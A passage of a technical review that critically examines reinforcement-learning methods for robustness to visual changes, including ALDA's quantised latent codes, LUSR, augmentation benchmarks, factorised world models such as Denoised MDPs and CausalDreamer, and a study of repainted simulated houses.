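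ALDA builds on QLAE, an autoencoder that allows each latent unit only a small set of values. The encoder turns a frame into 12 numbers, one per latent unit. Each unit has its own codebook of 12 permitted values, initially spaced evenly from −1 to 1. The decoder has to rebuild the frame from the permitted values alone. Since every combination is allowed, the 144 stored values can form 12¹², or about 9 trillion, different codes.

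If $z_j$ is the encoder's output for unit $j$ and $v_{jk}$ are the values in that unit's codebook, ALDA replaces $z_j$ with a weighted average:

$$\hat{z}_j = \sum_k w_{jk}\, v_{jk}, \qquad w_{jk} = \frac{e^{-\kappa |z_j - v_{jk}|}}{\sum_m e^{-\kappa |z_j - v_{jm}|}}.$$

With $\kappa = 100$, as in the main experiments, nearly all the weight goes to the nearest permitted value. An output far outside the usual range is therefore pulled back to its edge, and the other units stay as they are. Batra and Sukhatme compare this to associative memory, in which a partial or damaged cue brings back a stored pattern.

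Suppose one unit represents the angle of a pole and another the background colour. An unfamiliar colour produces the output (0.30, 2.50). The nearest permitted values are 0.27 for the angle and 1.00 for the colour, so the policy receives (0.27, 1.00), which represents an angle close to the correct one and a familiar colour.

The same step distorts the angle if the units mix the two factors. If one unit is half the sum of angle and colour, and the other is half their difference, the encoder outputs (1.40, −1.10), which the step changes to (1.00, −1.00). The angle is the sum of the two units, so it changes from 0.30 to 0.

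| Code | Encoder's output | After the pull-back | Angle the policy can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit for angle, one for colour | (0.30, 2.50) | (0.27, 1.00) | 0.27 |
| Half the sum and half the difference | (1.40, −1.10) | (1.00, −1.00) | 0.00 |

The pull-back gives a clear reason to want one factor per unit, which a linear policy alone did not. It would also fix the earlier fruit policy with weights $(0.9, 0.1)$, which failed when an extreme colour set the room unit to −12. If the unit can't go below −1, the orange scores $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ and the agent picks it up.

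However, the step can correct only values outside the usual range. If a new colour makes the encoder output an angle of 0.60 when the true angle is 0.30, the policy receives 0.64, a permitted value close to 0.60. The robot-finger encoders made similar errors with unfamiliar cube colours.

### ALDA's results

Batra and Sukhatme trained agents on four tasks: walking, balancing a pole on a cart, spinning an object with a finger, and catching a ball in a cup. They tested the agents on color hard and on a version of the Distracting Control Suite with a shaking camera and a video background. They ran five seeds per method and report learning curves rather than tables of scores.

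ALDA's rivals were:

- **DARLA** and **SAC+AE**, which both use autoencoders.
- **RePo**, which learns a model of the environment and tries to leave background distractions out of its code.
- **SVEA**, with images overlaid from a collection of 1.8 million photographed scenes.

ALDA did better than DARLA, SAC+AE and RePo in both tests. On color hard, it was comparable to SVEA, and sometimes equal, although ALDA was trained only in the original environment. All the methods did much worse with the video background and shaking camera. In that test, ALDA matched SVEA in balancing the pole and spinning the object.

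SVEA's advantage depended on training with photographs. When it trained on slightly recoloured scenes instead, it did worse than ALDA on color hard and about as well in the other test. This version also did worse in the training environment, so its lower score on color hard doesn't necessarily mean that its performance dropped more when the colours changed.

### Which part of ALDA makes it robust?

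The most informative comparison involves BioAE, another autoencoder that separates factors. BioAE scores similarly to QLAE on standard disentanglement benchmarks but has no codebooks and so no pull-back. Batra and Sukhatme trained soft actor-critic with each autoencoder on the walking task. The BioAE agent did well in both tests early on, then slowly got worse with more training. Batra and Sukhatme suspect that both agents overfit the training environment, but that QLAE could still map unfamiliar values to familiar ones.

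The comparison suggests that a disentangling method isn't enough to keep a policy robust. During training, a policy can come to rely on details that happen to be constant, even if the encoder has put them in separate units. But BioAE and QLAE differ in the constraints they use to separate the factors, as well as in the pull-back. The test also covers only one task and uses QLAE instead of the full ALDA, which softened the choice of values and dropped one of QLAE's losses.

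The BioAE comparison doesn't show whether the pull-back would work just as well with an entangled code. Another experiment comes closer to testing this. In the standard ALDA, the encoder handles each frame separately, and a small network then combines the codes of three frames to capture motion. When the encoder instead received all three frames at once, many units affected two or more parts of the walker's body. The agent kept the pull-back but became less robust, though it didn't fail completely. This result favours disentanglement, although the change also removed the network that combines the frames.

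It is also unclear what the pull-back does in these tests. ALDA trained in an environment whose colours never changed, so its autoencoder did not need a unit for background colour like the one in the example above. The colour units that Batra and Sukhatme show come from a model trained directly on color hard. In the main experiments, a new colour must affect units that learned to represent something else. Perhaps the pull-back helps by limiting how far each of these units can move.

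Tests of different values of $\kappa$ fit this explanation. At $\kappa = 1$, the weights spread over the whole codebook. If the codebook values are evenly spaced, every output of 1 or more becomes 0.37, so the step no longer retrieves a stored value but still keeps each unit within narrow limits. On the walking task, lowering $\kappa$ from 100 to 50, 10 or 1 made little or no difference to robustness and improved performance in the training environment. But limits alone can't be enough, because the agents that Stone and colleagues tested also confined each unit of their code to the range from −1 to 1, and a faint video background still halved their scores.

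Regularisation is another possible cause. ALDA applies very strong weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights of the encoder and decoder. An encoder with smaller weights tends to change its output less when the image changes, which could protect a policy however the units are arranged. The reported ablations vary $\kappa$, the number of units, the handling of frames and the use of reward to train the encoder, but none removes the weight decay. DARLA's high β raised the same doubt.

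Batra and Sukhatme don't report a disentanglement score because, they say, existing scores require the true factors. Instead, they vary one unit at a time and show the decoded images, in which each unit tends to change one aspect of the robot. But the positions of the robot's joints are available from the simulator, and Dunion and colleagues calculated a score for TED on tasks from the same suite. Without a score, we can't tell whether ALDA's more disentangled runs were also more robust.

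### Is augmentation a kind of disentanglement?

Batra and Sukhatme also argue that augmentation works because it produces "weak disentanglement". The argument rests on their theorem about value functions that irrelevant factors don't affect, which augmentation aims to produce. For such a function, the theorem requires every unit $z_k$ of the code to satisfy

$$\mathrm{cov}(\hat{s}_i, \hat{s}_j \mid z_k) = 0,$$

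where $\hat{s}_i$ is the code's estimate of any relevant factor and $\hat{s}_j$ its estimate of any irrelevant one. The rotated fruit code was a counterexample to this, but even if the theorem held, it wouldn't show that full disentanglement helps.

As they note, a code can meet the condition by keeping relevant and irrelevant factors in different units, or by containing no information about the irrelevant ones. Take a cart at position $x$ with a pole at angle $\theta$ and a background of colour $c$. All three of these codes qualify:

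- $(x,\ \theta,\ c)$, which is fully disentangled.
- $(x + \theta,\ x - \theta,\ c)$, which separates only the colour.
- $(x + \theta,\ x - \theta)$, which drops the colour and leaves everything else mixed.

A method that discards irrelevant detail might produce the third code. A robust agent trained with image augmentation could have any of these codes, so its success isn't evidence for the first one. The formal definition of weak disentanglement is even broader. It requires only that some unit leaves two factors dependent on each other, so a completely entangled code also meets it.

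They conclude from the theorem that augmentation needs data for every possible variation of the irrelevant factors. With ten colours each for the wall, floor and object, that would mean 1,000 combinations. But an agent can learn from a random sample of combinations, as SVEA does. In the theory of Uselis and colleagues, two combinations per value were enough for a linear classifier on a suitable additive code. The objection to augmentation is stronger for changes that nobody thought to include in the training data.

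### Separating only what differs between environments

An encoder can also divide its code into just two parts. *Domain Adaptation In Reinforcement Learning Via Latent Unified State Representation* describes a method, LUSR, that puts whatever is specific to one environment, such as the weather, in one part and whatever environments share in the other. The policy receives only the shared part.

The encoder learns this split from images of several environments. Two images from the same environment are encoded and their specific parts are swapped, and the decoder must still reproduce both originals. This works only if the specific part contains what the two images have in common, such as the colour of the grass, and the shared part contains the rest, such as the shape of the road. For a second loss, one shared part is combined with two different specific parts and both combinations are decoded.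 The encoder must then recover the same shared part from each resulting image.

The researchers tested this in a car-racing game. They collected 100,000 images from each of five versions of the game, then trained a policy in only one of them with PPO. Two of the other versions had new colours, and two had new colours and added patterns, such as a red blob. Two further versions were new to the encoder as well. The table gives average scores over three models, with each pair of familiar versions combined:

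| Method | Training version | New colours | New colours and patterns | New to the encoder: colour | New to the encoder: all changes combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUSR | 805 | 805 | 793 | 801 | 679 |
| DARLA, β = 30 | 851 | 827 | −67 | 807 | −73 |
| Ordinary VAE | 817 | 450 | 354 | 595 | 333 |

With β at 30, DARLA handled colour changes as well as LUSR did and much better than the ordinary VAE. This is good evidence for DARLA's approach, but DARLA failed with the added patterns, and in one version with new colours its score fell to 251 with β at 10 and 208 with β at 100. LUSR also had information about which images came from the same environment, which DARLA's loss doesn't use.

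The second experiment, in the driving simulator CARLA, is one of the few to change the lighting. Agents trained in the late evening and then drove at noon and in heavy rain. LUSR scored 1,125 in training, 1,176 at noon and 1,270 in rain. The ordinary VAE fell from 1,114 in training to 674 at noon and 846 in rain, and DARLA fell from 842 to 194 and 188. The researchers suggest that DARLA's encoder lost too much information in these more complex images. The scores come from the best of three models for each method, over only ten episodes, and the noon and rain conditions were probably new only to LUSR's policy, not to its encoder.

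During training on the racing game, LUSR's performance in the other versions held steady, whereas DARLA's and the VAE's gradually declined. The researchers conclude that irrelevant information in a code increasingly influences the policy as training continues. The BioAE agent's performance declined similarly. A policy that never receives the irrelevant part can't learn to depend on it. LUSR's results therefore support separating out irrelevant information and withholding it from the policy, without needing to disentangle the shared part.

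### The benchmarks in 2026

Wang and colleagues compared T2RD, their method with a divided code, with nine others on DMControl-GB. Its mix of augmentations consists of random convolution and random overlay. These are average scores over the five tasks, for a selection of the methods:

| Method | Main ingredient | Color hard | Video easy | Video hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ | Small image shifts | 603 | 578 | 129 |
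| SVEA | Overlaid images | 889 | 848 | 470 |
| PIE-G | Encoder pretrained on photographs | 896 | 835 | 680 |
| SGQN | Learned masks that exclude irrelevant pixels | 845 | 897 | 748 |
| T2RD | Divided code and two augmentations | 924 | 900 | 703 |

SVEA, a 2021 method, is already close to the best on the color hard test, so that test no longer separates the leading methods by much, but difficult video backgrounds still do. T2RD has the best score on most tasks with those backgrounds, but SGQN has a higher average because it does much better on the walking and ball-catching tasks.

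Part of T2RD's lead comes from its augmentation. On two tasks, Wang and colleagues also gave the same mix to its rivals:

| Task and test | SVEA | SVEA with both augmentations | T2RD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finger spin, color hard | 972 | 977 | 984 |
| Cartpole, color hard | 832 | 842 | 857 |
| Finger spin, video hard | 335 | 650 | 833 |
| Cartpole, video hard | 393 | 592 | 725 |

SVEA, which uses the same augmentation as T2RD, scores within 15 points of it on color hard. On the harder video test, the augmentation closes about 60% of the gap. T2RD's other components may account for the rest, but they include predicting the next code as well as dividing the code.

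Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *VIGOR*, training agents in unaltered environments and testing them under seven kinds of visual change, with ten seeds. Their method uses a world model, a learned model that predicts future codes. It shifts all the images in each batch slightly and overlays unrelated pictures on half of them. One loss trains predictions that start from an overlaid image to match the codes of later images without an overlay. A second loss pulls together the codes of the same image with and without the overlay.

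On six Control Suite tasks, VIGOR averaged 778, compared with 752 for SRM, which masks image frequencies, and 726 for SVEA. On four robotic manipulation tasks, it scored 132, compared with 92 for SRM and 83 for SVEA. On two of those manipulation tasks, VIGOR's score fell to 47% of its usual level without the overlays and to 33% without either matching loss. Park and colleagues describe its robustness as independent of the choice of augmentation because two other augmentations also worked well, but both were strong, so this doesn't show that VIGOR works without strong augmentation. Unseen camera rotations also remain difficult for it.

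*Dream to Generalize* (Ha, Kim and Kim, 2025) describes Dr. G, a 2023 method that also combines overlaid images with a world model. In tests with three seeds, Dr. G more than doubled the best earlier scores on several tasks with video backgrounds. But in Park and colleagues' wider test, which used seven kinds of visual change, it averaged 624 on the Control Suite, slightly below the 635 of DreamerV3, which has no special protection against such changes.

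Other methods add information that colour can't affect. *DeGuV* (Pham, Chi and colleagues, 2025) uses a depth camera to decide which pixels matter and blacks out the rest. This mask stays the same when the scene is repainted, but the colours of the remaining pixels can still change, so DeGuV also uses SVEA's method for learning from altered images.

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Park and colleagues include ALDA, TED or CMID in their comparisons. ALDA's published curves aren't directly comparable with their results, because its agents used smaller images and partly different tasks. The closest available comparison is from 2025, when ALDA nearly tied with SVEA, and several methods have since scored higher than SVEA.

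## Factorised codes in world models

Most of the agents described so far choose an action directly from the current code. An agent with a world model also predicts the codes and rewards that would follow from its actions, and uses these predictions to compare plans or train a policy. *Learning Task Informed Abstractions* (2021) points out that such an agent depends heavily on accurate predictions, and that their accuracy depends on the code. Several research groups have therefore tried to separate relevant from irrelevant information inside world models. There is still little evidence that this helps agents handle new appearances. The most direct test, from October 2026, found better planning with new backgrounds, but on only two tasks with 20 episodes each.

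### How an error spreads through a plan

Suppose a world model predicts a robot's position $x$ after each movement $a$, and has learned the rule

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + a_t + w\,c,$$

where $c$ is a background unit that was always 0 in training. Nothing in training forces the weight $w$ to be 0, so it might be left at 0.01. If a new background sets $c$ to 1, the next predicted position is wrong by only 0.01, which a policy that looks one step ahead would hardly notice. After 32 predicted steps, the error is 0.32. A planner that wants to move the robot from 0 to 1 will choose movements that take it only to 0.68. If each step also magnified the existing error by 5%, the final error would be 0.75.

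*Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* (2025) describes this problem in robots. Objects and backgrounds that were rare in training corrupt the predicted futures, so the robot chooses its plan based on false predictions.

Planners limit the build-up of prediction errors by replanning from a new image every few steps, but this doesn't help if the encoder makes the same error on every image. Longer plans don't always lower the success rate. In a simple maze, *JEPA-Bisim* (2026), which uses bisimulation to discard irrelevant detail, succeeded more often with ten-step plans than with five-step ones, on both the original and changed backgrounds.

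### Learning from distracting videos

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled World Models*, argue that agents learn slowly when the appearance of their environment varies, and that earlier disentangling methods start with no knowledge of the world. Their method first trains a model to predict videos full of distracting variation, with a penalty that favours a disentangled code. A new agent then learns its own task by trial and error, while latent distillation pulls its world model's codes towards those of the pretrained model. The agent's encoder keeps learning during this stage, unlike DARLA's, which was frozen after pretraining.

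The experiments mainly measure how fast agents learn. As in the tests of TED, the colours change midway through training and the agent keeps training, so most of each learning curve reflects adaptation. A test in DrawerWorld, a benchmark in which a robot arm opens and closes drawers, comes closer to measuring zero-shot transfer because one surface texture appears only in the evaluation.

A comparison with an agent that starts from scratch can't isolate the effect of disentanglement, because the pretrained agent has also learned from extra videos. The ablation that removes the disentanglement penalty is more informative. But Wang, Zhang and colleagues present it as curves without summary numbers, so it doesn't quantify how much the penalty adds to zero-shot robustness.

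### Sorting information by control and reward

A world model can also use a coarser division, with one group of units for everything the agent needs and other groups for the rest. Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Denoised MDPs*, proposed four categories, using the example of someone who opens a curtain to let in sunlight. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization*, illustrate the same categories with driving:

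| | Affects the reward | Doesn't affect the reward |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent can control it** | The curtain; the car's speed and position | A bird that the curtain scares away; the music in the car |
| **The agent can't control it** | The weather; the surrounding vehicles | A distant plane; remote scenery |

Denoised MDPs keep only the top-left group. It may seem strange to discard the weather, which affects how much sunlight comes in. But suppose that the reward is a sum,

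$$r = r_x(x) + r_y(y),$$

where $x$ is what the agent controls and $y$ changes by itself, without affecting $x$. If one plan earns 10 from $x$ and another earns 9, good weather might add 5 to both, and the first plan is still better. Information about $y$ can't change the choice.

This argument depends on a strict definition of "uncontrollable". A sailor can't control the wind, but the wind moves the boat, so it belongs in $x$. Liu and colleagues use a looser definition: anything the agent's last action doesn't directly affect. Surrounding vehicles are then uncontrollable, but a driver has to react to them, so they conclude that a policy needs both reward-relevant groups. The disagreement is partly about how to classify things like the wind, since both teams would give the sailor's policy information about it.

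The data alone don't determine the split, because a model could put everything in $x$ and still predict perfectly. Denoised MDPs therefore penalise information in $x$ more heavily than information elsewhere, using KL terms like the one in the β-VAE. Liu and colleagues' IFactor adds losses that make the relevant groups predictive of future reward and the others unpredictive of it. It does the same for actions.

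Liu and colleagues proved that their four groups can be recovered from images, actions and rewards under certain assumptions. The main ones are that the images and future rewards together determine all the underlying variables, and that the way they depend on those variables changes enough across the variables' values. The proof doesn't guarantee that each factor gets its own unit, because a car's speed and position can still be mixed within a group in any one-to-one way.

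The groups can be counterintuitive. In a pole-balancing task, IFactor put the cart's position in the controllable group and the pole's angle in the uncontrollable one, because a push moves the cart first and the pole a step later.

Both methods did well when distractions were present. On three Control Suite tasks with video backgrounds, the Denoised MDP agent averaged 598, while Dreamer, an earlier version of DreamerV3, averaged 228. Without distractions, Dreamer was slightly ahead, at 849 to 801. On a robot-desk task with flickering lights and a shaking camera, Liu and colleagues trained policies on different combinations of IFactor's groups. The policy that received only the two reward-relevant groups did best, and adding the irrelevant groups lowered its performance.

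However, these agents had trained with the distractions. The results show that sorting information helps an agent learn in a cluttered scene, but not whether it helps the agent cope with backgrounds that first appear after training.

### CausalDreamer: four groups in a pretrained model

*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas et al., 2026) added the four groups to an existing world model with 350 million parameters. The model had trained on recordings of 200 tasks, including video games, mazes and robotic manipulation. Its encoder, which was kept frozen, turns each frame into 4,096 numbers. The encoder had learned to do this by reconstructing images, without seeing actions or rewards.

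Four small networks re-encode these numbers, each producing a group of 1,024. If $V_t$ is the original code and $a_{t-1}$ the action that led to the current frame, group $k$ is

$$Z_t^k = \begin{cases} f_k(V_t, a_{t-1}) & \text{for the two controllable groups,} \\ f_k(V_t) & \text{for the two uncontrollable groups.} \end{cases}$$

Jha and colleagues trained the four groups so that a decoder could recover the original code from all of them together, and a small predictor could estimate the reward from the two reward-relevant groups. They then fine-tuned the part of the world model that predicts the future, so that it predicts the new groups instead of the original code.

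This design encourages separation but doesn't enforce it. Every group is computed from the whole frame, so an "uncontrollable" group can still encode the position of the robot's arm. The loss trains the relevant groups to contain information about the reward, but doesn't penalise the other groups for containing it too. Jha and colleagues acknowledge both gaps and didn't test whether the controllable groups capture the effects of actions.

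The agent chooses actions by sampling 256 sequences of 32 actions and predicting the total reward of each. It keeps the best 32, samples new sequences similar to those, and repeats this for four rounds. It replans every 16 steps. The scores below are averages over 20 episodes per task, scaled so that a random player scores 0 and an expert scores 1. Neither model was trained on data from the altered tasks.

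| Task and alteration | Original task: pretrained model | Original task: CausalDreamer | Altered task: pretrained model | Altered task: CausalDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catching a ball in a cup, new background | 0.120 | 0.172 | 0.088 | 0.175 |
| Turning an object with a finger, new background | 0.067 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.316 |
| Pushing a cube, replaced by a banana | 0.019 | 0.072 | 0.005 | 0.222 |
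| First maze, new layout | 0.447 | 0.494 | 0.260 | 0.240 |
| Second maze, new layout | 0.524 | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.363 |
| Third maze, new layout | 0.568 | 0.569 | 0.647 | 0.527 |

CausalDreamer averages 0.307 on the altered tasks, compared with 0.246 for the pretrained model. It does better with the new backgrounds and the banana but worse in all three altered mazes. On the ten original tasks that Jha and colleagues tested, CausalDreamer averages 0.199 and the pretrained model 0.175. In four entirely new environments, neither model did meaningfully better than random play.

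With a new background, CausalDreamer scored about twice as high as the pretrained model on one task and almost four times as high on the other. But most of this lead already existed with the original backgrounds. Averaged over the two tasks, CausalDreamer was ahead by 0.11 before the change and by 0.16 after it. The pretrained model's average fell only from 0.094 to 0.088, so a better code could have restored little lost performance. The pretrained model was also so close to random play that its score had little room to fall.

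The figures are also uncertain. In the cup task with the new background, the two models differ by the equivalent of less than two expert-level episodes out of 20, and Jha and colleagues report no significance tests.

To check whether extra training alone could explain the gains, they fine-tuned the pretrained model for the same number of steps without the four groups. This control averaged 0.167 on the original tasks, below the pretrained model, though over only ten episodes per task. They didn't run it on the altered tasks, where it matters most for robustness. The control also lacked the new encoding layers and the reward signal that shaped them. A better control would keep both but let the reward predictor read all four groups, which would show whether the division itself helps.

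### Where the background goes

Jha and colleagues also measured directly which parts of the code changed when only the background changed. They replayed the same movements in the cup and finger tasks against two backgrounds. In CausalDreamer, the two reward-irrelevant groups accounted for 79% of the change in the cup task and 74% in the finger task. In the original code, the corresponding half accounted for 44% and 46%, close to an even split.

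So the new code separates out background information only partly, even though it does so for backgrounds new to the encoder. About a quarter of the change still reaches the reward-relevant groups. A percentage also doesn't show how large that change is. For example, 21% of a 10-unit change in the whole code is 2.1 units, while 21% of a 30-unit change is 6.3. To judge the effect on planning, we would need to compare the change with the differences that distinguish a good position from a bad one.

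The planner doesn't take full advantage of the separation, either. The small reward predictor that reads only the relevant groups helps train the code, but the planner uses the world model's own reward predictor, which reads all four groups. The world model also mixes the groups freely when it predicts future codes. A new background can therefore still influence the choice of plan through the supposedly irrelevant groups. LUSR and IFactor withheld such information from the policy, and Jha and colleagues suggest a similar restriction as a next step.

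Even a perfect version of this split could mix the ball's position with its colour if both were in the same group.

### One change at a time in simulated houses

Knowing which visual changes harm a policy helps determine what a world model's code should separate. Srivastava and colleagues, whose end-to-end agents lost much of their success in repainted houses, designed their study to identify these changes. They trained each agent in one of five simulated houses, always with the same goal object in the same place. They then tested it in copies of that house from 25 starting positions that it hadn't used in training. They confirmed in the simulator that the reachable floor area and the number of goal objects stayed the same and that every starting position remained reachable.

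The researchers changed one of six things at a time: surfaces (walls, floors and ceilings), lighting, sky, the goal object, other objects, or small items of clutter. They tested eight kinds of agent. Some use PPO, either end to end, with recoloured training images, or with a frozen encoder pretrained on a large collection of images. The others have world models. They are DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, which predicts codes and rewards without reconstructing images and plans three steps ahead. The table gives success rates:

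| Agent | Original house | Lighting | Sky | Goal object | Surfaces | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| PPO, recoloured images | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| PPO, frozen I-JEPA encoder | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| PPO, frozen MAE encoder | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| PPO, frozen DINOv2 encoder | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
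| DreamerV3 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| TD-MPC2, frozen DINOv2 encoder | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

The last column includes every run, whereas the others leave out five DreamerV3 runs that never learned the original house.

New surfaces reduced average success the most, from 0.94 to 0.66. Clutter had no effect on the average, and new lighting lowered it only to 0.92, but the lighting change was mild and a stronger one might do more harm. The new sky shifted colours by about the same amount as the new lighting but hurt PPO much more. It altered the balance of red, green and blue inside the rooms, whereas the lighting mostly changed the brightness. Training on recoloured images reduced this drop, as one would expect if augmentation works best when it resembles the test.

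The loss from combined changes is not the sum of the losses from single changes. For PPO, the separate losses sum to 0.94, but the loss is 0.64 when all the changes occur together. For TD-MPC2, the separate losses sum to 0.34, but the combined loss is 0.45. A code that works under each change alone may therefore still fail when they occur together.

The agents with world models did better than end-to-end PPO when everything changed, whereas they should have done worst if planning magnified every misreading. The agents differ in too many ways to credit the world models for this result. TD-MPC2 also plans only three steps ahead, compared with CausalDreamer's 32, so its errors have little time to grow.

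The DINOv2 encoder made the clearest difference, raising success after all changes from 0.29 to 0.66 with PPO and from 0.51 to 0.83 with TD-MPC2. Srivastava and colleagues tested both improvements in a house with every change except clutter, and both were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The advantage of TD-MPC2 over PPO with the same encoder was not significant in that house, but it was in one where the objects' appearance had not changed.

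Pretraining alone can't explain this, because the MAE and I-JEPA encoders gave no reliable benefit over end-to-end PPO. DINOv2 is larger and learned from more images, so its advantage could come from its training method, size or data. None of these encoders was trained with a disentanglement penalty. Uselis and colleagues found partly additive codes in the DINO family, which might help, but Srivastava and colleagues measured only success, not the codes.

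The researchers conclude that a representation for planning must separate the layout of a space from its appearance. Their results show a need for robustness to new surfaces, but they didn't test whether separation would provide it, because no agent in the study had a disentangled code. In one house, new surfaces alone cut even the best agent's success from 1.00 to 0.70. Each house had only one new set of surfaces, so the researchers can't tell whether the drop was due to the house or to that particular set.

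The surfaces may also have been useful to the agents. An agent that always searches the same house for the same bed can use the wallpaper to work out which room it is in. A disentangled code would keep that clue in its own units, and training would not discourage the policy from using them as long as the wallpaper stayed the same.
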